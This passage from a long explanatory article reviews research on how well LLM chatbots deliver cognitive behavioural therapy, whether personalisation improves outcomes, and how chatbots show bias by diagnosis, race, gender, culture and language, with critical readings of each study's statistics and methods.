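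The researchers propose writing more rules into the chatbot's instructions. For example, if a user chooses food as a reward, the chatbot should also suggest looking for another option. This should work for problems the developers foresee, but not for others. Rule-based chatbots had the same limitation, and developers adopted LLMs partly to escape it.

### Knowing CBT and doing it

LLMs encode a lot of knowledge about CBT. *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (Sinha, Guttal and colleagues, 2026) tested four small, freely downloadable models on 220 multiple-choice questions based on licensing exams. In a preliminary study, experts also read conversations in which the models tried to apply CBT. They sorted the replies by technique and rated how effective each was.

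| Model | Exam score | Effectiveness in conversation (1 to 5) | Replies that validated or reflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 3.80 | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 4.11 | 55% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 90% | 3.94 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 96% | 3.53 | 67% |

The model with the best exam score did worst in conversation. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, their instructions differed in form, and only the gap between Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 was statistically significant. But the table doesn't support the idea that a model that passes the exam can provide therapy.

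Validation acknowledges what a person feels without questioning the thought behind it. To validate Tom's feelings, a therapist might say that it must be exhausting to lie there worrying. In Socratic questioning, the therapist would ask what he thinks will happen if he teaches after a bad night, and how it went the last time. Tom needs some validation, but Socratic questioning is more likely to weaken his belief that a bad night ruins the next day.

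In their main experiment, Sinha and colleagues tried to correct the bias. Their system first sorted the user's message into a situation, thoughts, emotions and behaviour, which makes a rudimentary case formulation. The model then drafted a validating reply, a Socratic question and an alternative way of seeing the situation, scored all three and sent the best. The team ran this on 14 cases taken from role-played therapy, with GPT-4o-mini continuing the patient's side, and measured the effect of the guidance with a formula of their own:

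F = (w × Δ²) ÷ (d + ε)

Here w is how confidently the model chose its technique, and Δ is how much the guidance changed the distance in meaning between the reply and the user's message. The term d is the distance between the guided reply and the model's usual replies, and ε is a small correction for how much those replies vary with the wording of the prompt. The three models averaged between 1.2% and 1.3%, which Sinha and colleagues interpret as a very modest effect.

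The percentage is easy to misread because the formula squares the change. If w is 1, Δ is 0.1 and the denominator is 0.8, then F = 0.01 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25%, even though the reply may have changed noticeably. The formula also measures changes in meaning, which can occur without any improvement in the therapy.

The paper's claim that all three models stayed biased towards validation doesn't quite match its counts. GPT-OSS chose validation for 115 of 140 replies and Mistral for 90, but Gemma 3 chose Socratic questioning for 109. The reviewers, not all of whom were clinicians, agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether the model had sent the best of its three drafts. If experts can't agree on which technique suits a given moment, studies can't measure very precisely how often a chatbot chooses the right one.

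The models above are much weaker than the ones most people use. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.6 Terra and GLM 5.2. Most of the team work for Sword Health, a digital health company. They sorted what therapists do into ten "moves", such as asking a question, reflecting a feeling, explaining how a problem works, challenging a belief and teaching a skill. Each model read a transcript of human therapy up to a certain point and wrote the therapist's next turn. An automatic classifier labelled the move, and the team compared it with the one the human therapist had made.

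The models asked far more questions than the therapists, and often kept asking about a topic after the client had said enough to act on. They seldom explained anything about the problem or the treatment, and they taught a skill mainly when the human therapist had already started the exercise. When the models led whole sessions with simulated patients, they asked fewer questions and reflected feelings more, but they almost stopped teaching skills. GPT 5.6 Terra explained and planned much more than the other models in these sessions. Based on these findings, a chatbot might interview Tom thoroughly about his nights but never mention a sleep diary.

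Older studies found the opposite problem. Like Acevedo's raters, Scholich and colleagues (2025) criticised chatbots, which they compared with therapists, for giving too much direct advice without asking enough questions, and for making generic suggestions. Newer models and instructions to act as a clinician probably explain the difference. The change helps Kira, whose danger comes to light only if someone asks. But questions should lead to a choice of treatment, and the newer models often didn't go on to provide one.

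Baldo and colleagues made the models behave more like therapists by having them choose a move from the list before writing. This roughly halved the average gap between the models' mix of moves and the therapists'. When a model made four attempts, at least one matched the therapist's actual move 63% of the time, up from 55%. Only describing the moves in the instructions had little effect. Even with the forced choice, skill teaching made up at most 2% of moves in the sessions that models led.

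Baldo and colleagues stress that a chatbot can resemble a therapist without being a good one. The therapists in the transcripts could also see their clients, and they spoke rather than typed, which makes turns shorter and more varied. A text chatbot might reasonably ask more questions because it can't see the client's face.

Giving a model textbook guidance may not help much. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Bedi, Bucur and colleagues (2026) had five small or older models write replies for 17 role-played sessions that licensed professionals had posted on YouTube. GPT-4o scored the replies. The professionals got 3.29 out of 6 for following a consistent strategy, and the models got between 1.76 and 2.71. When the software looked up relevant passages from CBT tutorials for the models, most of their scores fell. Qwen 7B's score for understanding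 the client dropped from 3.53 to 2.47.

The most likely cause is that the version with the tutorials received only the last three turns of the conversation, while the version without them received all of it. In one sample, the client had just been talking about exams, and a model using the tutorials asked what made it difficult to talk to "your father this week". Because the researchers changed both the tutorials and the amount of conversation, they can't tell how much harm the missing conversation did. But a chatbot can't easily fit treatment to a client when it lacks most of what they said, even if its tutorials are good.

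### The Limbic study

Herbener's second model, Sinha's three drafts and Baldo's list of moves all add a step to determine what the session needs before the LLM writes. Limbic, a company that sells mental health chatbots to health services, tested the most ambitious version of this idea in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, March 2026).

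The company calls its addition the Limbic Layer. An LLM produces the conversation, and specialised software guides it with clinical reasoning. Limbic's app uses the layer very little when someone is chatting freely and most heavily in structured therapy sessions. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes how these sessions explore the user's problem and then suggest exercises to suit it. Software like this could hold back the usual sleep tips for Tom until the conversation had covered his naps and bedtime.

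Each of the experiment's 227 participants had a live, unscripted session with one of three kinds of agent: an ordinary LLM (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same LLM with the Limbic Layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two expert clinicians then scored the anonymised transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, without knowing which kind of agent had conducted each session.

The LLMs with the layer scored higher than both the therapists and the ordinary LLMs on every skill assessed, including empathy, structure, cognitive restructuring and avoiding harm. Their average score was 43% higher than that of the ordinary LLMs, which therefore can't have averaged more than about 46 on the 66-point scale. The layer helped all four LLMs about equally. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* adds that clinicians preferred the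 agents with the layer to ordinary LLMs 82.7% of the time.

In the most striking comparison, 74.3% of the sessions with the layer scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions, which presumably means they beat a score that only 10% of human sessions exceeded. If the AI had only matched the therapists, about 10% of its sessions would have beaten that score.

Participants, however, gave the AI and the therapists scores that did not differ significantly. The experts may have noticed skills that patients can't judge, such as whether a technique suited the problem, or they may have rewarded clear structure and polished writing that made little difference to the participants. A trial that followed the participants over time could have distinguished these explanations, but each participant had only one session.

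The Hemingway Report's *AI Outperforms Human Therapists in Text-Based CBT Delivery* concludes that AI seems able to deliver CBT. However, the therapists had to work by text, which is not how most of them practise, and an LLM can write a well-organised paragraph in the time a person takes to type a sentence. The therapists might have done much better in person, though many patients would prefer to type. The study is good evidence that the added layer improves what an LLM writes in a session, but weaker evidence about therapists in general. A single session also can't test whether the chatbot keeps track of homework, detects that treatment isn't working or revises its formulation.

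Limbic's team led the study, and the company has an interest in the outcome. Blind rating protects against some of the bias this might cause, but not against biased choices about which therapists to recruit, how to run the sessions or what to measure.

The paper also examined how people fared in ordinary use, drawing on 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 users. Some had downloaded the app in North America for general well-being, and others were NHS Talking Therapies patients in England who used it alongside a human therapist. Over about ten weeks, 51.7% of those with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less.

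This difference would be impressive in a randomised trial, but here the users largely determined their own exposure. The layer does most in structured sessions, so people who worked through these got more of it than people who only chatted. They may have been more determined, or less ill, to begin with. Suppose that 60% of determined users recover and 25% of the rest, and that the layer makes no difference at all. If 77% of the high-exposure group are determined, but only 23% of the others, the recovery rates will be:

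high exposure: 0.77 × 60% + 0.23 × 25% = 52%

lower exposure: 0.23 × 60% + 0.77 × 25% = 33%

The invented figures reproduce Limbic's result without any benefit from the layer. People who start to feel better may also use the app more, which would produce the same pattern. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as symptoms at the start, but determination is hard to record. To find out what the layer does for patients, Limbic would have to randomly assign users to the app with or without the layer. One trial of another therapy chatbot has made a similar comparison with ChatGPT.

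### How much personalisation matters

The case against generic chatbots assumes that treatment works better when it is tailored to the patient. Nye, Delgadillo and Barkham (2023) tested this in *Efficacy of personalized psychological interventions*, a review of 17 randomised trials (7,617 patients) of human therapy and online programmes. Nine trials (5,134 patients) had the data to compare personalised treatment with a standard treatment already known to work.

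| What the researchers fitted to the patient | Trials | Advantage over standard treatment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything (all trials) | 9 | 0.22 | 0.05 to 0.39 |
| Anything (without trials at high risk of bias) | 7 | 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Techniques or modules | 4 | 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.74 |
| Intensity of treatment | 3 | 0.14 | 0.07 to 0.21 |
| Type of therapy | 2 | 0.06 | −0.10 to 0.21 |

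The advantage is real but small. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 6, an effect of 0.14 is less than one point on the questionnaire, and 0.22 is about 1.3 points. In six trials, personalised treatment beat waiting lists, discussion groups and other minimal support with an effect of 0.89. Most of the benefit seems to come from getting a sound treatment at all, with a little more from fitting it to the person.

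Small gains still add up in a large service. Nye and colleagues calculate that, at an effect size of 0.14, a service would need to personalise treatment for 12.7 patients for one to have a better outcome. That is about 79 in every 1,000 (1,000 ÷ 12.7), not the 127 given in the paper.

Choosing particular techniques for each patient gave the largest average effect, and Herbener's chatbot was weak at this kind of personalisation. But results varied widely across the four trials, and the interval runs from almost no benefit to a substantial one. In most of the 17 trials, patients also knew whether they were getting "personalised" or "standard" treatment, which may have raised their hopes and so improved their scores. A chatbot could produce the same effect just by telling users it had prepared a plan especially for them.

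Treatment choices based on a rule or decision guide did better (0.26) than those left to a clinician's judgement (0.06). This could favour software, which can apply a rule consistently. However, the two trials that relied on judgement were also the only two in which clinicians chose a type of therapy, so Nye and colleagues can't tell whether the difference came from how the choice was made or from what was being chosen. In one 1992 trial that was not part of the combined analysis, standard treatment worked better than personalised treatment.

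The review also gives a reason to be careful with Limbic's recovery rates. It cites a study of past patient records that used an algorithm to work out whether CBT or counselling would have suited each patient better. Among patients who happened to have received the better match, 62.5% improved, compared with 41.7% of the others. That gap of about 21 percentage points corresponds to an effect size of roughly 0.5, more than twice the average in the randomised trials. The study and the trials did not use identical methods, but comparisons of records often show larger effects than the trials that follow.

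Other research also suggests that standard treatment can work well with little tailoring. In *Challenging the gold standard*, a researcher describes a meta-analysis which found that CBT designed for several disorders works as well as CBT for a single disorder. *A systematic review on personalization of treatment components in IBIs* reports that in internet-based treatment, individual support from a person seems to add only a little to standard automated support, although more severely depressed patients may gain more from guidance. In the Stockholm trial, individual feedback made no detectable difference.

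These findings weaken the claim that a chatbot must match a therapist's formulation before it can help anyone. If Tom has ordinary insomnia, a standard programme of no naps and a later bedtime might help him nearly as much as a tailored one. But the chatbot would have to deliver the full programme. The sympathetic questions and scattered tips that general-purpose models tend to produce don't amount to the standard treatment tested in these trials.

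The trials also leave out much of what a good therapist does. Only one adapted treatment while it was under way, and none varied the therapist's manner, such as how directive to be. Therapists in the standard groups presumably still slowed down for a confused patient or dropped the plan for a frightened one, so the trials compared deliberate personalisation with the adjustments therapists make anyway. The average effect also cannot show whether a programme fits people from different cultures, who may describe distress differently.

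Most importantly, people in a trial of treatment for depression or anxiety have already had some check that they have that problem. Kira typed the same sentence as Tom, but even an excellent standard programme for insomnia would be the wrong response to Kira. A developer who relies on standard treatment therefore needs an assessment that can tell them apart, and has to repeat it during treatment because Tom could lose his job too.

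## Bias by diagnosis, race, gender and culture

Kira and Tom typed the same sentence but needed different treatment. Bias is the reverse problem, in which two people with the same needs get different treatment because one of them is Black, female or an immigrant, or has a diagnosis that frightens people. Different treatment isn't always bias, since a therapist might reasonably ask a refugee with insomnia about experiences she wouldn't ask Tom about. But if she assumes without asking that those experiences explain the insomnia, she is treating him as a typical refugee rather than as an individual. A chatbot can therefore go wrong by ignoring a user's identity or by making too much of it.

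### How bias gets into a chatbot

An LLM learns from text that describes some groups much more often, and more accurately, than others. McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, note that clinicians tend to picture someone with anorexia as a thin, rich, white girl, and that about 70% of participants in eating disorder research are white. A model trained on this literature has few examples of a poor Black man with anorexia. Andrea Putica, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, criticises the datasets of psychiatry in general as "overwhelmingly Western, white, and high-income" (quoted in Kusterbeck, 2025, *Growing Ethical Concerns Surround AI Therapy Chatbots*).

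Training models not to write openly racist text doesn't remove the underlying associations. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still linked African Americans with stereotypes about their upbringing, while describing them in extremely positive terms.

Clinical records can pass on the judgements of the people who wrote them. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* measured the share of negative sentences in psychiatric patients' emergency notes. That share predicted a diagnosis of schizophrenia better than the patient's sex, race or known risk factors did. The paper treats negative language as a sign of clinician bias, though severe psychosis might lead to both the language and the diagnosis. Either way, a model trained on such notes would learn to associate negative language with schizophrenia.

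Bias can also enter through the ratings people give a model's replies during training. Developers use these ratings to build a reward model, a second program that scores new replies in the raters' place. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models predicted human preferences about 4% less accurately for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream white English. The reward models often gave the texts in African American Language lower scores, and they favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in African American Language.

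Users don't have to state their race for it to affect a reply. In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to guess the ethnicity, age and gender of people who had posted on Reddit. It inferred from a mention of knotless braids that one author was a Black woman. A researcher who checked 100 posts agreed with its answers on race 94% of the time. Most disagreements about race, age or gender arose because GPT-4 guessed when the researcher thought the post gave too little information.

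Stored notes can also give a chatbot clues about a user's background. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reports that several high-performing models interpreted the same emotional situations differently depending on whether the user's profile described someone wealthy and well connected or someone facing economic or social barriers. Adding a disadvantaged profile changed their answers more often than adding an advantaged one. The memory that lets a chatbot follow up on earlier conversations can therefore also make it less fair.

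### Changing one detail at a time

To test a chatbot for bias, researchers send it the same message more than once and change only one clue to the writer's identity. Comparing the replies that real Black and white users receive can't isolate bias, because the two groups may write about different problems.

Suppose a researcher collects 100 messages about low mood and sends each one to a chatbot twice, once beginning "I'm White" and once beginning "I'm Black". She records whether each reply recommends therapy.

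| Which version got a recommendation of therapy | Messages |
|---|---|
| Both | 70 |
| Only "I'm White" | 12 |
| Only "I'm Black" | 4 |
| Neither | 14 |

"I'm White": (70 + 12) ÷ 100 = 82%

"I'm Black": (70 + 4) ÷ 100 = 74%

The gap of 8 percentage points comes entirely from the 16 messages whose two versions got different results. An LLM can answer the same message differently on different occasions, so some of those 16 might have differed even without the change of race. If chance were the only cause, they would tend to split evenly, but a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would still occur about 8% of the time. The researcher has a reason to test more messages, but can't yet conclude that the change of race caused the gap.

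This method shows that the identity clue caused the difference, which is hard to establish with human therapists. But few people begin a message by saying they are white, and most of these tests stop after one reply. The method also can't show whether a difference is harmful.

### Stigma attached to a diagnosis

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, tested whether LLMs are prejudiced against people with mental disorders. They took short descriptions of fictional people from a long-running survey of the American public. One description fits major depression without naming it: for two weeks John has woken up feeling flat and heavy, and he enjoys nothing, can't sleep and feels worthless. Others fit schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, and a control case has only ordinary worries. They varied the person's race, gender and education to make 72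 descriptions, and asked the models 14 multiple-choice questions about each.

Six of the questions measured stigma. Five asked how willing the model would be to work closely with the person, socialise with them, be their friend, live next door to them or have them marry into the family. The sixth asked how likely the person was to be violent. The models were GPT-4o and four versions of Meta's Llama. All had instructions based on clinical guidelines, including one not to stigmatise.

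GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%, rising to 43% and 79% for alcohol dependence. No model showed any stigma towards the person with ordinary worries. All but the smallest model were more negative about schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than about depression. Every model always refused to have the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family, and the largest Llama model almost always judged the person with schizophrenia likely to be violent. Larger models did not consistently show less stigma than smaller ones.

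Questions about accepting someone into the family by marriage don't literally apply to a program, so these answers can only show what attitudes the model has absorbed. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict how a model behaves towards a user. They also tested replies to users with symptoms such as delusions, which is closer to therapy but addresses a different question. Still, a therapist who expected violence from everyone with schizophrenia would probably listen to those patients less well.

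In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), Sankar, Nafar and colleagues extended the experiment to eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and added four conditions, including bipolar disorder and eating disorders. They also had the models write out their reasoning, which showed much more stigma than the final answers did. One model was willing to accept Mary, who had depression, into the family because her condition was treatable, which implies that an untreatable condition would be grounds for rejecting her.

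The reasoning also treated the person with ordinary worries as possibly ill, a mistake that did not show in the multiple-choice answers. Models did this more when told to act as a therapist. Opus 4.5 had the fewest such problems, with 18 compared with 40 to 58 for most of the others. However, Opus 4.5 also identified the problems, which may have favoured it, although its ratings agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample. The looser of the study's two thresholds also counts statements rated as only mildly stigmatising. BetterHelp, which sells online therapy with human therapists, funded and carried out the research.

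Chatbots' tendency to treat ordinary unhappiness as illness may matter more to most users than their negative answers about living next door to a fictional person with a mental illness. Someone who is worried, a little sad and sometimes sleeps badly may need to hear that this is normal.

### Race and gender in diagnosis and treatment

*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (Bouguettaya et al., 2025) tested four LLMs on ten psychiatric cases, each in three versions that left out the patient's race, implied it, or stated that the patient was African American. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist compared the diagnoses and treatment plans. They found that the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied the patient's race, but they saw little bias in diagnosis. Gemini was the least biased model, and NewMes-15 was the most biased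 even though it is a version of Llama adapted for medicine.

"Little bias" may understate the bias found. *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias* reports that raters scored most diagnoses 1.5 or less on a scale from 0 to 3, so some could still be at the midpoint. The study was also small, with 120 outputs from four models and three versions of each of ten cases. Each model answered each version only once, so the raters couldn't tell how much the plans would have varied by chance. The raters also knew they were looking for bias, which may have influenced them.

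In a much larger test of diagnosis, McCalla and colleagues wrote 1,152 descriptions of people with eating problems, varying race, gender, age, income, fluency in English and whether the person lived in a city. They asked ten models from five companies to give a single diagnosis for each description. Half the descriptions were clear cases of anorexia, and the models recognised almost all of them regardless of the patient's identity. The other half were ambiguous, and the diagnoses varied greatly with the patient's identity. The models diagnosed depression in 24.8% of white patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 25.4% of white patients, 15.6% of Black patients, 7.4% of Latino patients and 46.4% of Asian patients. They were also less likely to diagnose anorexia in patients with low incomes.

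If a chatbot mistakes anorexia for depression, it may encourage someone to plan pleasant activities while they continue to starve. The contrast between clear and ambiguous cases may also explain why Bouguettaya and colleagues saw less bias in diagnosis than in treatment. The facts often leave several treatments open, which gives a model more room to rely on stereotypes.

But McCalla and colleagues overstate their main result. They write that Black patients were over six times more likely than white patients to receive a diagnosis of depression. The figure of six is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a diagnosis (the chance of getting it divided by the chance of not getting it). The percentages give a simpler answer:

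62% ÷ 24.8% = 2.5 times as likely

The racial difference in depression diagnoses ran in opposite directions for men and women, so it is misleading to summarise it as a higher rate among Black patients. White women never received the diagnosis in 720 replies, so about half the white men must have received it to produce the average of 24.8% for white patients. Black men were less likely than white men to receive it. The higher rate among Black patients therefore comes entirely from women, at least three-quarters of whom must have received the diagnosis.

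It is also odd that ten models from different companies all produced zero for white women. McCalla and colleagues say the clinical text was identical for every group. They have published the descriptions, and someone else should check them before anyone relies on the exact figures.

Other studies have found that advice changes with the patient's background. In Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), researchers gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and found that all nine might recommend different treatment for the same condition depending on the background. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues instead varied who was asking, sending 41 models the same psychiatric cases as if from a clinician, a relative or the patient. Many models gave clinicians something like a colleague's opinion, and gave relatives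 and patients simpler advice with more hedging. The patient's messages also contained misspellings and missing apostrophes, so writing style may explain some of the difference. Simpler advice may suit a worried relative, but it gives less information to someone who has only a chatbot.

### Empathy, and what a reply blames

Gabriel and colleagues ran one of the first studies of whether chatbots are equally empathetic to everyone. They used programs trained to detect empathy to score GPT-4's replies to Reddit posts about mental health. Replies to posters who seemed to be Black scored 2% to 13% lower than replies to posters whose race was unclear (the paper also gives the upper figure as 15%). For posters who seemed to be Asian, the gap was 5% to 17%.

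These were different posts by different people, so the gap may reflect what they wrote about. In a second experiment, Gabriel and colleagues took 11 posts that gave no clue to the author's identity and added a phrase such as "I am a 32yo Black woman". GPT-4's empathy scores hardly changed. This suggests that the gap in the first experiment came from something other than a race label, such as the posts' topic or dialect. Some people may still get colder replies because of how they write, and telling the model to ignore race might not help them. The first experiment also relied on GPT-4 to guess each author's race, and it included only 47 posts from apparently white authors.

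Ordinary Reddit users were not even-handed either. Their replies to apparently Black authors averaged 0.447 for empathy, compared with 0.503 for apparently white authors.

Results for gender are mixed. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) found that the empathy of replies varied considerably with the user's stated age, gender and culture. In one example, the reply to a woman from a Confucian culture drew on that culture, while the reply to a man from an English-speaking country focused on solving the problem. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) had GPT and Claude explain medical diagnoses to patients and found no difference in empathy between men and women. Empathy did differ between patients who had finished only high school and those with medical training, but a doctor may not want the same explanation as other patients. The models also graded their own empathy, which is weak evidence that patients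 would find the explanations empathetic.

A chatbot that is equally warm to everyone may not understand everyone equally well. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" to the start of more than 1,300 posts by people in distress, many of them suicidal, and changed nothing else. Whatever identity the sentence gave, the six models they tested were about equally likely to engage with the writer, recognise a risk of suicide and suggest a crisis line. But some models changed their account of what was wrong. One post mentioned surgery, self-harm, rent and a relationship. When the writer was identified as white, the reply mentioned "financial worries", but when the writer was identified as an immigrant, the same model wrote "your immigration status" instead. In reply to another post, a model described the writer's shame about her emotions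 as shame about her bisexuality.

Gemini-3.8-Flash blamed the writer's identity in 8.7% of its replies to marginalised groups in one set of posts, compared with 0.3% for straight, cisgender, white or Christian writers. In the other set, the figures were 4.6% and 0.5%. The rates were highest for immigrants, at 34% in the first set and 14% in the second. Immigrants were also among the least likely to be offered help designed for their group. Fewer than 3% of replies to them included such help, compared with 15% to 28% of replies to LGBTQ+ writers.

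Goel and colleagues borrow the term "compassionate othering" for this pattern. Nothing in the post supports the explanation, though it may sometimes be right, since discrimination does make people unhappy. If the man who has felt low since he changed jobs mentioned that he was an immigrant, a chatbot might explain his mood entirely by that and miss the harsh remark in his first week. A therapist could ask him whether being an immigrant had anything to do with how he felt.

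### Whether newer models have closed the gaps

Some of the differences that worried researchers in 2024 are now small or absent. In Goel's study, all but one of the gaps in how often models failed to engage were at most 2%, and none of the gaps disadvantaged marginalised writers. Moore et al. and Sankar et al. both found that race and gender did not affect stigma.

Studies outside mental health are also somewhat encouraging. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* found that a patient's race had no significant effect on GPT-5.4's dental diagnoses, treatment plans or referrals. The exception was extra imaging, which changed in 2.4% of cases for Black patients and in about 1% for others. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* found no significant racial differences in GPT-5's accuracy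 on written cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate for Hispanic men than for white men, but the researchers made 108 comparisons, and a few would probably look significant by chance.

Older models weren't uniformly biased either. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* lists several studies that found racial bias in GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and others that found little or none. A good result for a new model may therefore reflect an easier test rather than an improvement. Reading an X-ray, for example, usually leaves less room for interpretation than deciding why someone is unhappy.

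There is less evidence on therapy itself. McCalla and colleagues left out GPT-5 and Gemini, and none of the 2026 studies repeats Bouguettaya's comparison of treatment plans, so we don't know whether the best current models still propose worse treatment for Black patients. Goel's results suggest that the tendency to blame identity may have grown. Two of the newer models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, did so most often, while the small Phi-4-mini almost never did. This may be because models that write more about a user's life have more opportunities to make things up about it.

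### Language and culture

Many therapy techniques carry assumptions about how people should live. Suppose a woman who lives with her husband's parents says her mother-in-law criticises her cooking. A chatbot might advise her to set boundaries, put her own needs first and consider moving out. This advice treats independence as healthy and obligation as a burden, and she may not agree. Following it could also start a conflict that leaves her worse off. A therapist from a different background might make the same mistake, but a good one would ask what the family expects and what she wants to preserve.

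There is little direct evidence on how often chatbots give such advice. Moore and colleagues cite one study that found ChatGPT poor at recognising cultural differences in a therapeutic setting. They cite another in which LLMs followed CBT guidelines more closely than human peer counsellors but showed less cultural understanding, so a model can apply CBT correctly and still recommend the wrong change.

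The language of a question also affects the answer. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* gave LLMs the same information about a friend's depression in English and in Chinese. In English, the models judged the depression more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Earlier research had found a similar difference in people, so the models may have reproduced real differences in attitude. It isn't obvious which answer is correct, so someone writing in Chinese might miss out on treatment, or someone writing in English might be sent for treatment they don't need. A bilingual user could get different advice depending on which language they used.

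Telling the models to answer as a person born and living in China also changed some of their answers, but the effect depended on the model. This remedy is crude, because a chatbot that treats every Chinese user as an average Chinese person is still generalising. Goel and colleagues recommend asking people how they understand their own problem, as clinicians already do.

LLMs are also trained on far less text in most other languages than in English, so they are likely to write less naturally in those languages and miss more of what users mean. This matters most for safety, because people often express suicidal thoughts indirectly. A crisis filter developed in English might miss other languages' equivalents of "My family would be better off without me." Goel and colleagues tested only English posts, with mostly American crisis services, so their reassuring results on suicide risk may not apply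 elsewhere.

Clinical trials can't fill these gaps if the people concerned aren't in them. Even a trial that recruits some people from a minority usually has too few to study separately. Suppose a trial gives 100 people a chatbot and puts 100 on a waiting list, and ten in each group belong to the same minority. The margin of error on the effect size (d) is roughly:

whole trial: 1.96 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.28

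minority: 1.96 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.88

If the chatbot has a medium overall effect of 0.5, the trial can show that it works on average. For the minority, the same result would be compatible with a very large benefit or with some harm.

People with the most stigmatised conditions are often missing from trials too. Moore and colleagues point out that the Therabot trial screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. This was a sensible precaution, but the trial therefore can't show how a chatbot would treat some of the people LLMs have been most biased against.

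### Bias among human therapists

Therapists are biased as well, beginning with whom they agree to see. The sociologist Heather Kugelmass tested this in *Sorry, I'm Not Accepting New Patients* (2016). She had callers leave messages asking 320 psychotherapists in New York City for an appointment. The callers' names and speech suggested that they were Black or white, and middle-class or working-class. Therapists offered an appointment to 28% of white middle-class callers, 17% of Black middle-class callers and 8% of working-class callers of either race.

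Chatbots don't turn people away because of their accent or name. For a working-class caller who has left a dozen messages for therapists and heard nothing, that access may matter more than a modest bias in the chatbot's replies. But the audit measured access and the chatbot studies measured advice, so comparing their percentages can't show whether therapists or chatbots are more biased overall.

McCalla and colleagues review research showing that American clinicians disproportionately diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients with symptoms of depression or mania, but are more likely to diagnose a mood disorder in white patients with similar symptoms. Clinicians also diagnose depression more readily in women than in men with identical symptoms, and tend to miss anorexia in men, ethnic minorities and poorer people.

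The ten LLMs made some of the same mistakes as clinicians, including missing anorexia in Black, Latino and poorer patients. But they diagnosed both anorexia and depression less often in women than in men, contrary to what research on clinicians would predict. The models had to choose a single diagnosis and no clinicians judged the same cases, so the study can't show whether LLMs or clinicians are more biased.

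*Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* gave AI models and professionals the same cases to test whether a history of trauma would distract them from the correct diagnosis. In one case, the patient had obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and had also experienced physical or sexual trauma. The models rated OCD as a better fit than the professionals did, at 6.8 compared with 5.9 when the trauma was sexual. When they had to choose one diagnosis, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude always chose correctly. Llama chose post-traumatic stress disorder instead in 37.5% of the OCD cases, and only when the patient had experienced sexual trauma. The better models seem less likely than professionals to give too much weight to one striking fact in a written case. The study didn't test whether they would also be fairer about race.

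### One biased model or many biased therapists

A biased chatbot reaches far more people than a biased therapist, and the variety among therapists gives patients some further protection. Suppose one therapist in five would mistake a Black woman's anorexia for depression. If therapists make this mistake independently, the chance that two in a row will make it is 1 in 25. If a chatbot makes the mistake because of how it was trained, asking it again, or asking a friend who uses the same chatbot, is much less likely to help than seeing a second therapist.

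But therapists' mistakes aren't independent, because therapists learn from the same textbooks and grow up with many of the same stereotypes. Kugelmass's callers met the same pattern across a city. Patients also can't easily get a second opinion if most therapists won't offer them an appointment.

Switching to another company's chatbot is easier but may not help much. Sankar and colleagues found that models from different companies tended to stigmatise the same conditions in similar ways, probably because they were trained on similar text. In McCalla's study, the models often disagreed about individual patients, but all ten diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in white ones. A user who consulted a second model might therefore get a different answer that was still biased.

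Bias is much easier to measure in a model than among therapists. A developer can send a model thousands of matched messages in an afternoon, but researchers can't show a therapist the same patient twice, changing only the patient's race, without the therapist remembering the first meeting. Developers can also apply a correction to every conversation at once, while training is unlikely to change a whole profession so quickly. When Goel and colleagues gave the models instructions written with a clinician, the share of replies to marginalised writers that blamed their identity fell below 1% in both sets of posts, and crisis resources appeared in at least 93% of replies.

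The instructions in Goel's study also made the models less likely to mention identity, which could leave a user who had experienced racism feeling ignored. In Gabriel's earlier study, telling GPT-4 to take race, gender and age into account removed the significant differences in empathy, but similar instructions didn't work consistently for GPT-3.5 or for a model trained on mental health data.

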